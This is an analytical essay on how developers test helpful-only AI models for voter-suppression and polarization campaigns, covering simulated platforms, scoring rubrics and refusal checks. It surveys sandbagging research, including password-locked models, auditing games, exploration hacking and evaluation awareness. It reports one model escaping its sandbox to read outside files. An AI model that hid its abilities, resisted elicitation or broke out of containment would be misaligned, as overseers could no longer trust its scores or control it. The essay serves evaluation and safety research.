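Mythos 5.1 refused the influence campaigns. It also refused about 86% of malicious tasks when Anthropic tested it operating a computer, and about 90% of malicious coding requests. It could still be misused at those rates, but a helpful-only model would refuse very few such requests.

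Anthropic's descriptions of the previous generation support the same reading. The Mythos 5 system card describes the model as having "relevant safeguards lifted", which is more accurate than "no safeguards". Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour, a category that includes cooperating with a user's misuse. That would be a strange result for a model trained to follow harmful instructions.

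Anthropic confusingly uses two names for the same variant in the Fable 5.1 card. It attributes the campaign result to "the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1" in one place and to the helpful-only variant of Fable 5.1 in another. Customers do not get this variant by joining the Mythos programme. Help Net Security also uses an ambiguous label. It gives a bug-finding score for Claude Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled", which could mean without its filters or without its harmlessness training.

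For some tasks, a fully trained model can stand in for a helpful-only one. Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3 for their cybersecurity comparison because it refused only 0.7% of the time. But an outside tester who gave Anthropic's campaign task to Mythos 5.1 would get a refusal and learn almost nothing about what the model can do.

### Checking for leftover refusals

Even a helpful-only model may hold back by refusing openly, writing a weaker message than it could, skipping a step, or attaching a disclaimer that exposes the campaign. In a long task, one early lapse of this kind can lower the score for everything that follows.

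Testers can begin by sending the model a set of plainly harmful requests and counting the refusals. OpenAI measured a near-zero refusal rate for the altered gpt-oss this way. But short requests may not reveal that a model refuses partway through a campaign, so testers also have to read the transcripts of the misuse test itself.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such review. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade them for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions of Opus 4.6, the final version and a helpful-only one, so only some of them bear on whether the helpful-only model held back.

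For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version, all from biology and chemistry tests that trained models tend to refuse. The review looked mainly for deliberate underperformance, and no transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for it. When a random sample of 500 contains no cases of a problem, the true rate is probably below about 0.6% (3 divided by 500). That figure assumes the grader would have recognised every case. It also applies only to the tests in the sample, and a model might comply with biology questions but hesitate to deceive voters. An influence test has only a few dozen long runs per model, so people could check all of them for refusals.

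A low score with no visible refusal is harder to interpret. Testers could give the model a legitimate version of the task, such as an honest campaign to raise turnout with the same tools, schedule and number of messages. If the model does much better on the honest version, it may be holding back on the deceptive one, though the deceptive campaign may also be more difficult.

### Matching the test version to the release

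The release model should be willing to run the honest campaign too, so the two versions can be compared on it. If both run it equally well, removing the harmlessness training probably did little damage to the skills a campaign needs. Nikolić and colleagues made a similar check after fine-tuning a small Llama model to refuse mathematics. Its accuracy on social science and humanities questions was 83.6% before the training and 84.6% after, so learning to refuse one subject had not made it worse at these others.

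The tested version can also differ from the released one because the developer made them at different times. Training continues up to release, so a developer may test an early snapshot to leave time for testing. OpenAI's gpt-oss study used a near-final version, which OpenAI described as similar in capability to the release. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If the tested version is stronger, the ceiling it sets still holds for the release, although it may be higher than necessary. If the release is stronger, as happened with GPT-4, the developer has to repeat the test or widen its margin.

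In the section of the Fable 5.1 card that includes the campaign test, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot. A variant with reduced harmlessness training can't have the same weights as that snapshot, so the statement doesn't show how closely the two match. Anthropic could show this by publishing both versions' scores on several harmless tasks, including an honest campaign.

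### Who gets to test such a model

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 card, although under Section 1.5 outside evaluators may also receive a helpful-only version, which has no harmlessness training. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model of the next release before it came out, but this does not mean they had a helpful-only version.

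Anthropic also now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers switched on, because more capable models call for stricter security, according to Section 5.2.1 of the card. An evaluator could therefore receive a model that rarely refuses and still find some requests blocked. In the section's outside test of whether hidden instructions could hijack the model, an older model replaced Fable 5.1 in 23% of runs. Tests of election misuse should trigger fewer substitutions, because these classifiers target biology and cybersecurity.

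Without outside access, everyone else has to trust the developer's account of its own model. An independent group could try different tools, look for remaining refusals and question the scoring. Nikolić and colleagues asked leading developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, to measure the effects of jailbreaks on tasks that are actually harmful.

The argument against giving outside testers a helpful-only model is that each additional holder is another target for theft. A thief would not need to jailbreak the model, and the developer could not switch off the stolen copy. Testers also need to protect their own systems from the model. During one partner's test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

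The danger of a theft depends on what the thief takes. A thief with the release model's weights could probably train away its refusals, so stealing the helpful-only weights would mainly save them some work. A stolen login to a hosted helpful-only model would give a person with no technical skill a model ready to run a campaign. The developer can limit that danger by keeping the weights on its own servers, recording everything the account does and closing it when the test ends. An outside group could then check a campaign result without holding the model, although the developer would see every method the group tried.

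## Building and scoring a voter-suppression test

Anthropic built a set of imitation social media platforms where a helpful-only model could run its campaign. It described them in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and substantially revised the test that July.

In Anthropic's earlier election tests, someone asks a model for help with political deception. These tests can show whether the model will write a misleading post, but not whether it could keep dozens of accounts active and consistent for a month.

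### The simulated platforms

The model works inside an agentic harness, which is software that lets it repeatedly call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. In the July version, which Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the tools let the model create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track how those posts perform. The simulation covers several platforms, and the posts exist only inside it.

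The model receives its instructions from a hypothetical operator who wants a campaign lasting several weeks. The passage of time is presumably simulated too, since Anthropic runs dozens of campaigns for each model.

During the test, the simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how quickly they can act. Anthropic calls such obstacles friction. The April version also included "counter-engagement", which probably means simulated opposition to the campaign's messages. Without friction, the test would mostly measure writing and scheduling. Real operators lose accounts, and a campaign that collapses at the first ban poses little threat, so the model has to notice when an account is gone, work out which plans depended on it and carry on with what remains.

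Claude models also play the people whom the campaign targets, according to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, and the model can adapt to their reactions. The card doesn't describe how Anthropic writes these characters, but it does describe the method for a separate set of conversation tests. Policy experts specify a person's character, goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that person's messages. The simulated person in those tests is the misuser rather than a target of the campaign.

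### Two scenarios

In the voter-suppression scenario, the operator wants to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate, so the target is already chosen. The domestic polarization scenario leaves more of the strategy to the model, which has to find social divisions to inflame.

Running both the suppression and polarization scenarios helps testers distinguish a general weakness from one specific to a certain kind of campaign. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it performed worse than Claude Opus 4.8 in both scenarios, but for somewhat different reasons. In the suppression campaign, its accounts behaved in patterns that made them easier to detect. In the polarization campaign, it struggled to keep its accounts coordinated after the simulated platforms had flagged them as inauthentic. A developer that ran only the suppression scenario might have missed this coordination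 problem.

A second scenario can also help detect leftover refusals. A helpful-only model might still be slightly reluctant to interfere with voting but fully willing to stir up arguments. A low suppression score alongside a high polarization score would therefore be a reason to reread the transcripts. Two scenarios are still a small sample, and both take place on social media.

### The first version

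In the April version, Anthropic marked campaigns against 70 success criteria per scenario and reported the average share that the model met. Anthropic gives two examples of criteria in its May card for Opus 4.8: posting at realistic times for an account's stated location, and revising content in response to engagement data. A marker can check the first from the times of the posts. The second takes more judgement, because a model might look at the data and then change its content for another reason.

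According to the May card, Anthropic ran each scenario three times at each of three levels of friction, for nine campaigns per scenario. Opus 4.8 did clearly better than earlier models, and Anthropic traced the improvement to how it responded to suspensions and other friction. The quality of its content had hardly changed, so a test of writing alone would have shown almost no difference between Opus 4.8 and its predecessors.

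Readers can easily mistake the share of criteria met for the share of campaigns that succeeded. Anthropic wrote in its public update on election safeguards that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had "completed more than half the tasks" without safeguards. The figures in the system cards support this if one averages the two scenarios, but on polarization alone both models met less than half of the criteria. Neither figure measures how many campaigns would have worked, because a campaign could meet 40 criteria and still fail if one of the other 30 was essential.

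### The July 2026 revision

Anthropic explains the revision by pointing out that platforms' defences and the methods of influence operators have both grown more sophisticated. It strengthened the simulated defences and made the task more demanding. Three of the changes make the environment more realistic:

- To create an account, the model now has to obtain a phone number and an email address. This gives each account a cost, so a ban sets the campaign back further than it would if replacements were free.
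- The model can read replies to its own posts. Real operators can do this too, and without it a model could adjust its campaign only from numbers such as views and likes.
- The operator can change the campaign's objective partway through. A model that has followed one plan from the start then has to redirect accounts that already have a history, without making them contradict themselves.

Anthropic gives greater realism and completeness as the general reason for these changes. The more specific effects are a matter of inference.

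The revised test also changes the difficulty tiers, which now vary the size of the operation instead of the amount of friction. Size is varied through the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic gives no separate reason for the switch, but size is closely related to uplift. A lone operator can already run a few fake accounts by hand, so a model might mainly add the labour to run many. The drawback is that the tiers no longer show how much a model's performance depends on the strength of the defences.

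Anthropic also rewrote the marking scheme, now worth 32 points, so that marking would be more objective, more consistent and based more closely on how real operations work. It raised the number of runs at each tier from three to eight. It didn't say why, but it probably did so because results on long tasks vary from run to run, since an early ban can change the rest of the run.

| | First version | Revised version |
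|---|---|---|
| Difficulty levels | Three levels of friction | Three sizes of operation |
| Runs per scenario | 3 per level, 9 in all | 8 per level, 24 in all |
| Marking scheme | 70 success criteria | 32-point rubric |
| Published score | Average share of criteria met | Median score at the largest size |

Despite the increase in runs, the published score is based on about as many campaigns as before. The first version's average appears to cover all nine campaigns in a scenario, while the revised score uses only the eight at the highest tier. The revised score is still an improvement because all eight campaigns have the same difficulty, so differences between them come from the model and chance rather than from a mix of easy and hard settings.

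Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even as percentages, because the environment, task, rubric and averaging method all changed. Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the suppression criteria in the first version and scored 21 out of 32, or about 66%, in the second, but this doesn't mean that the model got worse. The order of the models also changed. In the last card to use the first version, published on 30 June, Anthropic reported a higher suppression score for Opus 4.8 than for Mythos 5, but in July Mythos 5 scored higher.

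Anthropic dealt with this by running three older models through the revised test alongside Opus 5, so the July results can be compared with one another. Only three models have been tested on both versions, which is very few for building a conversion between the old and new scores. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also switched order between versions, and no conversion that preserves rank could reproduce that.

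### From item scores to a median

Anthropic didn't publish the items of the 32-point rubric in the Opus 5 card. The rubric below is an invented example with eight items, each worth up to four points, and includes scores for one imaginary campaign.

| Item | Points out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Sets up accounts that fit the plan | 4 |
| Keeps each persona consistent | 3 |
| Chooses a suitable audience | 3 |
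| Writes messages suited to that audience | 4 |
| Coordinates activity across platforms | 2 |
| Recovers after bans | 2 |
| Adjusts to replies and engagement data | 3 |
| Carries out the operator's change of objective | 2 |
| **Total** | **23** |

The testers run the same scenario seven more times and get totals of 26, 19, 25, 9, 27, 22 and 24. In order, the eight scores are:

9, 19, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27

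With an even number of runs, the median is the average of the two middle scores, which here is (23 + 24) / 2 = 23.5. A rubric that awards only whole points can therefore produce a median score ending in a half.

The mean of the same runs is 175 / 8, or about 21.9. It is lower than the median because one campaign scored only 9, perhaps because the platforms banned every account in the first week. If that campaign had scored 24 instead, the mean would have risen by almost two points and the median by only half a point. The median is therefore a more stable measure of a typical run, but it gives little information about the best run, which scored 27 here and may matter more to a misuser who can try several times.

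### People or models as markers

Two scenarios, three tiers and eight runs of each combination make 48 campaigns per model, and each campaign includes weeks of activity by many accounts. Experts could score all of them, but it would take a lot of their time, and two experts might disagree about what counts as a consistent persona. A model can score every campaign quickly using the same instructions. Anthropic doesn't say in the Opus 5 card which method it uses for this test.

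A program can score some items on its own. In Anthropic's separate test of whether hidden instructions can hijack Claude in a web browser, a program inside the environment checks whether each attack succeeded. A similar program could count the accounts still active on a campaign's last day or compare post times with the accounts' claimed locations, but it couldn't determine whether a message suited its audience.

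Changing the model that grades a test can change the scores. In June, Anthropic replaced the Claude model that grades its test of malicious coding requests with a newer one, and warned that the results might look slightly different from those in earlier cards. Later changes to a test can have larger effects. Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of the malicious coding requests in the 30 June card and 89.42% in the July card. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the evaluation, but does not say which update caused this one. A developer that wants to follow campaign scores over time would need to keep the same grader or regrade the old transcripts with the new one.

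Using a grader from the same family as the model under test creates another problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the evaluators in Anthropic's alignment assessment come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The objection is fairly strong for the campaign test, because Claude both runs the campaign and plays the audience. If Claude also grades the result, a style of message that Claude models find convincing could earn warm replies from the simulated users and high marks from the grader, whatever people would think of it.

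Experts can check the model's marking by scoring a sample of campaigns without seeing its marks. If the model's marks are always two points higher, the testers can correct for the difference. If the experts and the model disagree about which campaigns are better, the rubric is probably too vague or the model is a poor judge, and adjusting the marks won't fix that. For the April version, independent evaluators reached results consistent with Anthropic's, but the card doesn't name them or describe their method.

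### Marking steps or effects

Both versions of the test mainly measure whether the model carries out a campaign competently. They could instead measure what the campaign achieves, for instance by asking the simulated users, before and after the campaign, whether they intend to vote.

Marking the steps a model completes makes the result depend less on how the testers wrote the simulated voters than measuring effects would, though effects seem closer to the actual concern. Measuring effects would overrate a clumsy campaign if the voters were easily discouraged and underrate an excellent one if they were stubborn. Some dependence remains when marking steps, because a criterion such as revising content after looking at engagement data still involves the audience's reactions. Steps also match Anthropic's Tier 1, which concerns the share of a campaign's infrastructure that a model can automate.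 They fit Tier 2 less well, since that tier also requires building relationships and changing beliefs.

Scoring by steps can give a high mark to an operation that would be useless in practice. In the invented rubric, a model could score 28 out of 32 with full marks on every item except recovery from bans. If the platforms banned all of its accounts in the second week, that zero would matter more than the other seven items together. Testers could set a minimum for the essential items or publish the item scores alongside the total. The score can also be too low, because a model might find an effective way to run a campaign that the rubric's writers hadn't thought of and lose points for skipping steps it didn't need.

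### How strong the simulated defences should be

If the simulation bans every account within a day, all models will score near zero, and a developer might conclude that they lack ability when the simulation was too harsh. Most of the capable models will score near the top if it bans nothing, and the test won't distinguish between them.

The test is meant to set a ceiling on misuse, which is a reason to lean towards weaker defences. The test score T is a ceiling only if it is at least as high as M, the misuser's score. Defences stricter than those of real platforms lower T without changing what the misuser could do outside the simulation. Defences that are too weak raise T, which makes the ceiling less informative but keeps it safe. Anthropic's decision to strengthen the defences in July is reasonable if real platforms have improved as much as it believes. But a misuser can choose where to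 operate, so the simulated defences should be compared with those of the most weakly defended platform that still reaches enough voters, rather than the average one.

Real platform staff can also study a new operation and change their methods to catch it. In its work on hidden instructions, Anthropic warns against tests that use a fixed set of attacks, because a model can do well on known attacks and fail on new ones. In the campaign test the model is the attacker, and if the defences follow fixed rules, it might work out what triggers a ban and avoid it for the rest of the run. Its score would then overstate how long it could last against people who adapt. As with weak defences, this error would make the ceiling too high, which is safer than making it too low.

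Testers could run several levels of friction, as Anthropic did in the first version, instead of picking one. They could combine that with the newer size tiers, but three levels at each of three sizes would take 72 runs per scenario instead of 24.

### Keeping the campaign off real platforms

A trial on real social media would settle some of these questions about defences, but it would also be an influence operation. The trial would deceive people who hadn't agreed to take part, and some of them might stay at home on election day. Telling them beforehand would remove the deception the trial is meant to measure. The trial would also break the platforms' rules.

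A simulation needs an imitation of every tool that would normally reach the outside world. Since July the model has had to find phone numbers and email addresses, so the testers also need a simulated source for those, or the model could end up buying real ones. Imitation tools are not enough if the model can also run code on a machine with an internet connection. Mythos 5.1 got out of its sandbox in one partner's test, so cutting the connection is safer than relying on the model to use only the tools it was given.

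The records of the test also need protection. A transcript from a successful run contains finished messages, a plan for the accounts and a history of what got past the defences. A detailed rubric is less dangerous, but it would still give an operator a checklist for a competent campaign. If it reached later models' training data, their scores would be harder to trust. These are good reasons not to publish the full rubric, but a developer can still show it in confidence to an outside reviewer, who could check whether the items measure what the developer says they do.

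## Checking that the test draws out full ability

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster on AI chips. Anthropic had set a threshold of a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, the model reached 427-fold with an experimental set of tools, more than double its result with the standard ones. The standard result was therefore below 214-fold, so the model passed the threshold only with the experimental tools.

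That task was harmless, so refusals can't explain the gap. A helpful-only model could underperform on an election campaign for the same reason, and the developer would then set its upper bound on misuse too low.

### Ordinary causes of a low score

Poor tools usually show up in a transcript as repeated errors and awkward workarounds. The model might call a broken function five times, or lose track of a persona because it has nowhere to keep notes. Testers can repair the tools, add missing ones and try more than one harness, as a misuser with two months to work would. In the Mythos 5.2 card, quoted by thezvi, expert teams working on hard scientific problems also reported significant tool difficulties that were not necessarily the model's fault.

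When a run is too short, the transcript often breaks off mid-plan, or the last weeks of the campaign show much less activity than the first. Limits on how much text the model can take in at once can also lower its score. On one cybersecurity test, a later version of Opus 4.6 did worse than an earlier one, and Anthropic traced the drop to a quirk that affected the model only when it had less room for text. Testers can raise these limits until the score stops improving.

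If the instructions are weak, the model may do competent work on the wrong task, such as writing a campaign plan and waiting for approval instead of carrying it out. Someone who knows influence operations should rewrite the instructions, and the testers should try several versions because it is hard to predict which will work. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that different models improved with different prompts, and that some of the helpful prompts had no apparent connection to the task.

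A lack of task-specific training is harder to spot. When this is the problem, the tools work and the model pursues the right goal, but it makes the same beginner's mistake in every run, such as writing all its personas in the same voice. If the misuser could fine-tune the model, the testers should also fine-tune it, using examples of good work. This may not help much, since OpenAI found that training gpt-oss on hacking problems made little difference.

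Testers can't tell from a single transcript that they have made too few attempts, so they have to compare runs. If the scores vary widely and the best score was still rising as they added runs, they stopped too early.

Testers sometimes know that a score understates a model's ability but can't correct it. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions so rarely that testing before release would miss them. The company judged the model "clearly under-elicited" and said this undermined its confidence in the results. It had no other test of that ability ready.

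### The median and the best run

Suppose that eight suppression campaigns, marked out of 32, receive these scores:

8, 11, 13, 14, 16, 17, 21, 28

The median score is 15, the mean is 16 and the best run scores 28. If campaigns become dangerous at 24, the median and mean are well below that threshold, but one campaign exceeds it.

The median is a poor estimate of the worst case because a misuser may be able to try repeatedly and keep the best attempt, here the 28. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of reaching 24, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which is 49% for five attempts and 74% for ten.

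Eight runs also provide little information about rare successes. If none of the eight had reached 24, the true success rate could still be quite high, because a model that succeeds 31% of the time would fail all eight runs in about one test in 20.

A misuser can exploit the model's best run more easily while planning a campaign than once it is live. In private, they can have the model draft 50 plans and use only the best one. Once the campaign is live, each failure loses them accounts and may alert the platform, and they can't postpone the election to try again. The realistic worst case is therefore probably between the median and the best run, and closer to the best for someone who can run several campaigns at once.

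Anthropic is more cautious in its tests for catastrophic risks than in its influence test. For Opus 4.6, it tested several versions from different points in training, including helpful-only ones, and took all their scores into account. Many of the published results come from whichever version scored highest. For influence campaigns, it publishes the median of eight scores. Publishing all eight would take one more line and would show readers both the median and the highest score.

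### A skilled person directing the model

In Anthropic's campaign test, the simulated operator sets the objective and later changes it, but the model does the rest of the work alone. A real operator could review that work every day. Someone who knew the platforms might have spotted telltale patterns in how Mythos 5's accounts behaved and told the model to fix them. A model can therefore be too unreliable to run a campaign alone but still be very useful to a professional.

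Testers could recruit people with political campaign experience and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would use ordinary software, and the other would also have the helpful-only model. Both would run the same campaign on the same simulated platforms, with equal budgets and 40 working hours each. The model would also run the campaign alone. Markers would score the results without knowing who had produced them.

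In an invented result, professionals score 14 alone, the model scores 15 alone, and the professionals score 26 with the model. The uplift for these professionals is 12 points. Testing only the model would have understated what they could achieve with it by 11 points. The testers would need to repeat the comparison with novices, who might gain more because they start lower, or less because they can't recognise the model's mistakes.

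Anthropic has run similar comparisons in biology. In a trial with Opus 4.6, people who had the model performed about twice as well as a control group, although experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi quotes estimates instead. Expert teams worked on a problem with the model for up to 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. These estimates suggest that the models save a lot of time, but they are weaker evidence than a control group's measured performance.

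### Sandbagging and hidden ability

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Anthropic, a model might do this when it can tell it is being tested for a dangerous ability, to avoid the extra scrutiny or safeguards that a high score would bring.

Sandbagging could also arise by accident, including in helpful-only models. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model not to refuse may stop only its open refusals and leave a hidden tendency to do the task badly. Such a model would pass a simple refusal check and still score below its ability.

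Testers can't easily tell whether they have recovered all of a model's hidden ability, because they don't know how much there is. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding a known amount of ability. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the better performance without the password.

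On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the better ones, was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

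Taylor's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, turned the problem into a contest. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. To cause false alarms, it gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, and the only model it judged fit for release was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

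The blue team did better at recovering ability than at detecting sandbagging. Training on one correct example from a test restored full performance in the sandbagger the team tried it on, and later analysis showed this training would have worked on the other. But some honest models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden ability and lowered most scores. This suggests that removing refusals for a helpful-only test may do nothing about sandbagging.

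A model might also resist the training meant to reveal its ability. Jang, Falck and colleagues studied this in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). They used a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails in the same way, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from its rewards. They trained a model to write subtly faulty code whenever it saw the name of a common safety-testing tool. It passed about 65% of the code tests normally and about 20% when the name appeared. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure.

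Fine-tuning on good examples again restored the coding ability after rewards had failed to. It took about 100 training steps on a smaller model's solutions, which the researchers had filtered for quality. In a similar experiment on biology questions, 10 steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. A separate model could also tell the sandbagger from models that were simply weak by reading their outputs. Jang and colleagues caution that their sandbaggers reasoned openly about underperforming, which made them easier to catch.

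Other methods work on the model's internals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that small edits to a model's internal activity recovered hidden ability as well as fine-tuning did. Finding the right edit took as few as two to five pairs of recordings. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes an older method of adding random changes to a model's weights in the hope of disrupting whatever holds it back. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this method, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models sandbagged and 4% where they did not, too small a difference to be a reliable sign of sandbagging.

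These findings are hard to apply to a voter-suppression test because fine-tuning needs good examples. Nobody has a set of expertly run suppression campaigns to train on, and making one would create dangerous material. Examples of honest turnout campaigns would be safer, but training on them might not draw out the deceptive skills. In Greenblatt's experiments, training on one subject often recovered ability in others. In the auditing game, such training failed for the model that sandbagged on only one kind of task. Real sandbagging may also be harder to undo than a password lock, since researchers install the lock with a brief round of training.

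### Anthropic's checks for sandbagging

Anthropic reviewed 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts. For any test it had run on the helpful-only version, it used only transcripts from that version. A grading model flagged possible sandbagging and other concerning behavior, and a researcher read every flagged case. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

Anthropic also looked for abilities that seemed to disappear during training. It compared successive versions of the model on about 200 tasks and found eight on which a later version did clearly worse than an earlier one. On three, later versions refused more often, while the helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly. Anthropic found harmless explanations for another three. It could not fully explain the last two, which concerned weapons-related knowledge, but thought ordinary variation was the likely cause. This comparison could catch a model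 that began to sandbag partway through training, but not one that had done so from the start.

Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected", but thinks current models that did it consistently would probably reveal their intentions in writing at some point. thezvi doubts that this will remain true of more capable models and suggests comparing a model's dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. Here, testers could compare its performance on election misuse with its performance on an honest turnout campaign.

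Anthropic also says in the more recent Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 system cards that its monitoring surfaced no sandbagging. The Opus 5 finding comes from monitoring the model's use inside the company, mostly on ordinary work, where a model would have little reason to hide a dangerous ability. It therefore provides little evidence of how a helpful-only model behaves in an influence test. The auditing game is another reason for caution, since the blue team read many transcripts from a sandbagging model without finding anything suspicious.

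### When a model suspects a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it gives signs of suspecting that it is being tested. A model that can't tell tests from real use would have trouble sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) only on tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

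How often a model voices suspicion is an imperfect measure of how often it suspects a test, because it can recognise one without saying so. According to thezvi, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but the UK AI Security Institute found it better at recognising tests when asked. Mythos 5.2 may therefore be more suspicious than earlier models, or just more likely to say so.

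Anthropic tried to measure the effect of this awareness by suppressing patterns in Opus 4.6's internal activity that distinguish a test from an ordinary conversation. Suppressing one pattern made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse. Awareness of a test might therefore make a fully trained model look safer than it is. However, the same suspicion could also help a model recognise real misuse and so make it more cautious outside tests too.

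A helpful-only model may score below its full ability because it puts in too little effort. If it recognises that a campaign on imitation platforms is artificial, which may be easy, it might not protect its accounts from detection. That would lower its score even if it were not deliberately hiding its ability.

Testers can check whether the way a task is labeled changes how well a model performs. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that presents harmless questions as a measure of dangerous ability. The prompt includes a warning that models with more than 10 correct answers will have some of their abilities removed. The comparison includes only questions that the same model answered correctly without the warning, so a drop can't be due to ignorance. An election tester could adapt this by giving a model the same honest turnout campaign to run twice, described first as ordinary work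 and then as a dangerous-capability test.

### Gains after release

A test measures what a model could do with the tools available at the time. People then build better harnesses, share instructions that work and connect the model to new software, so the same weights can support a more capable campaign a year later. The margin d has to cover that growth as well as any weaknesses in the original test.

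Developers can try to forecast these gains. Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and setup. Five initially said it could or probably could. After contacting them to clarify their answers, Anthropic counted none of the 16 as holding that view. thezvi objects that asking what is likely can't rule out a dangerous ability, because even a 10% chance would be concerning. Forecasts for influence campaigns should likewise give the chance of crossing the threshold, not only the most likely outcome.

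The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test whenever a much better harness appears and strengthen the model's safeguards if the score has risen. If the weights are downloadable, the margin has to be large enough from the start.

### Judging a low score

A reader who sees a low score from a helpful-only model can ask:

- Did the testers have at least as much skill, time and money as the misuser they had in mind?
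- Did the score level off as they improved the tools and instructions and allowed longer runs?
- Do the transcripts show the model failing at the campaign itself, or struggling with the setup?
- Has the developer published the best run and the number of attempts?
- Has anyone measured what a skilled person achieves with the model?
- Does the model do much better on an honest version of the task, or after training on a few good examples?
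- When did the testing take place, and have better tools appeared since?

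## Results in 2026 and how they were judged

Between April and September 2026, helpful-only Claude models went from meeting about half the criteria in Anthropic's influence test to scoring near the maximum on a harder version. Anthropic said in April and July that its models would still need substantial human direction. In September, it called the result for its newest model inconclusive.

### The first version

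Anthropic published the first scores in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows the average share of the 70 success criteria that each helpful-only model met in each scenario, with the mean of the two scenarios added.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44.1% |
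| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 37.9% |

The averages are consistent with Anthropic's April statement that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though the company didn't explain how it counted. Counting suppression alone would have added Opus 4.6 to the list, and counting polarization alone would have removed Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview met 50.8% of the two scenarios' 140 criteria, or about 71, one more than half. If Anthropic ran nine campaigns per scenario in April, as it did in May, meeting 11 fewer criteria in a single campaign would have put the model below half.

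Meeting half the criteria is also different from reaching Tier 1, which requires a model to automate more than half of a campaign's infrastructure steps. The criteria also covered other tasks, such as revising content in response to engagement data, so a model could meet half of them without reaching Tier 1, or reach Tier 1 while meeting fewer than half.

### The revised version

The July scores, out of 32, are medians from eight campaigns at the largest size. Anthropic tested four models for the Opus 5 card and added Mythos 5.1 in September using the same method.

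| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The four models in the July card have fairly similar scores, and none of them leads in both scenarios. Mythos 5.1, which is not one of the four, leads in both. It gained 5.5 of the 8 points that the best earlier model missed on suppression, and 2.5 of the 6 that Opus 5 missed on polarization.

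Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic describes its helpful-only variant in the system card's summary as more capable than Opus 5 on the influence test and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The high score in September was therefore not peculiar to one model. If this ranking holds in each scenario, Opus 5.5 scored between 23.5 and 29.5 on suppression and between 26.0 and 28.5 on polarization.

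Anthropic's next release was Mythos 5.2, in November. Based on the company's general capability index, thezvi estimates that it is almost twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. The July test could show little of an improvement that size in running campaigns, because the new model's median could exceed that of Mythos 5.1 by at most 2.5 points on suppression and 3.5 on polarization.

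### How far chance could move the scores

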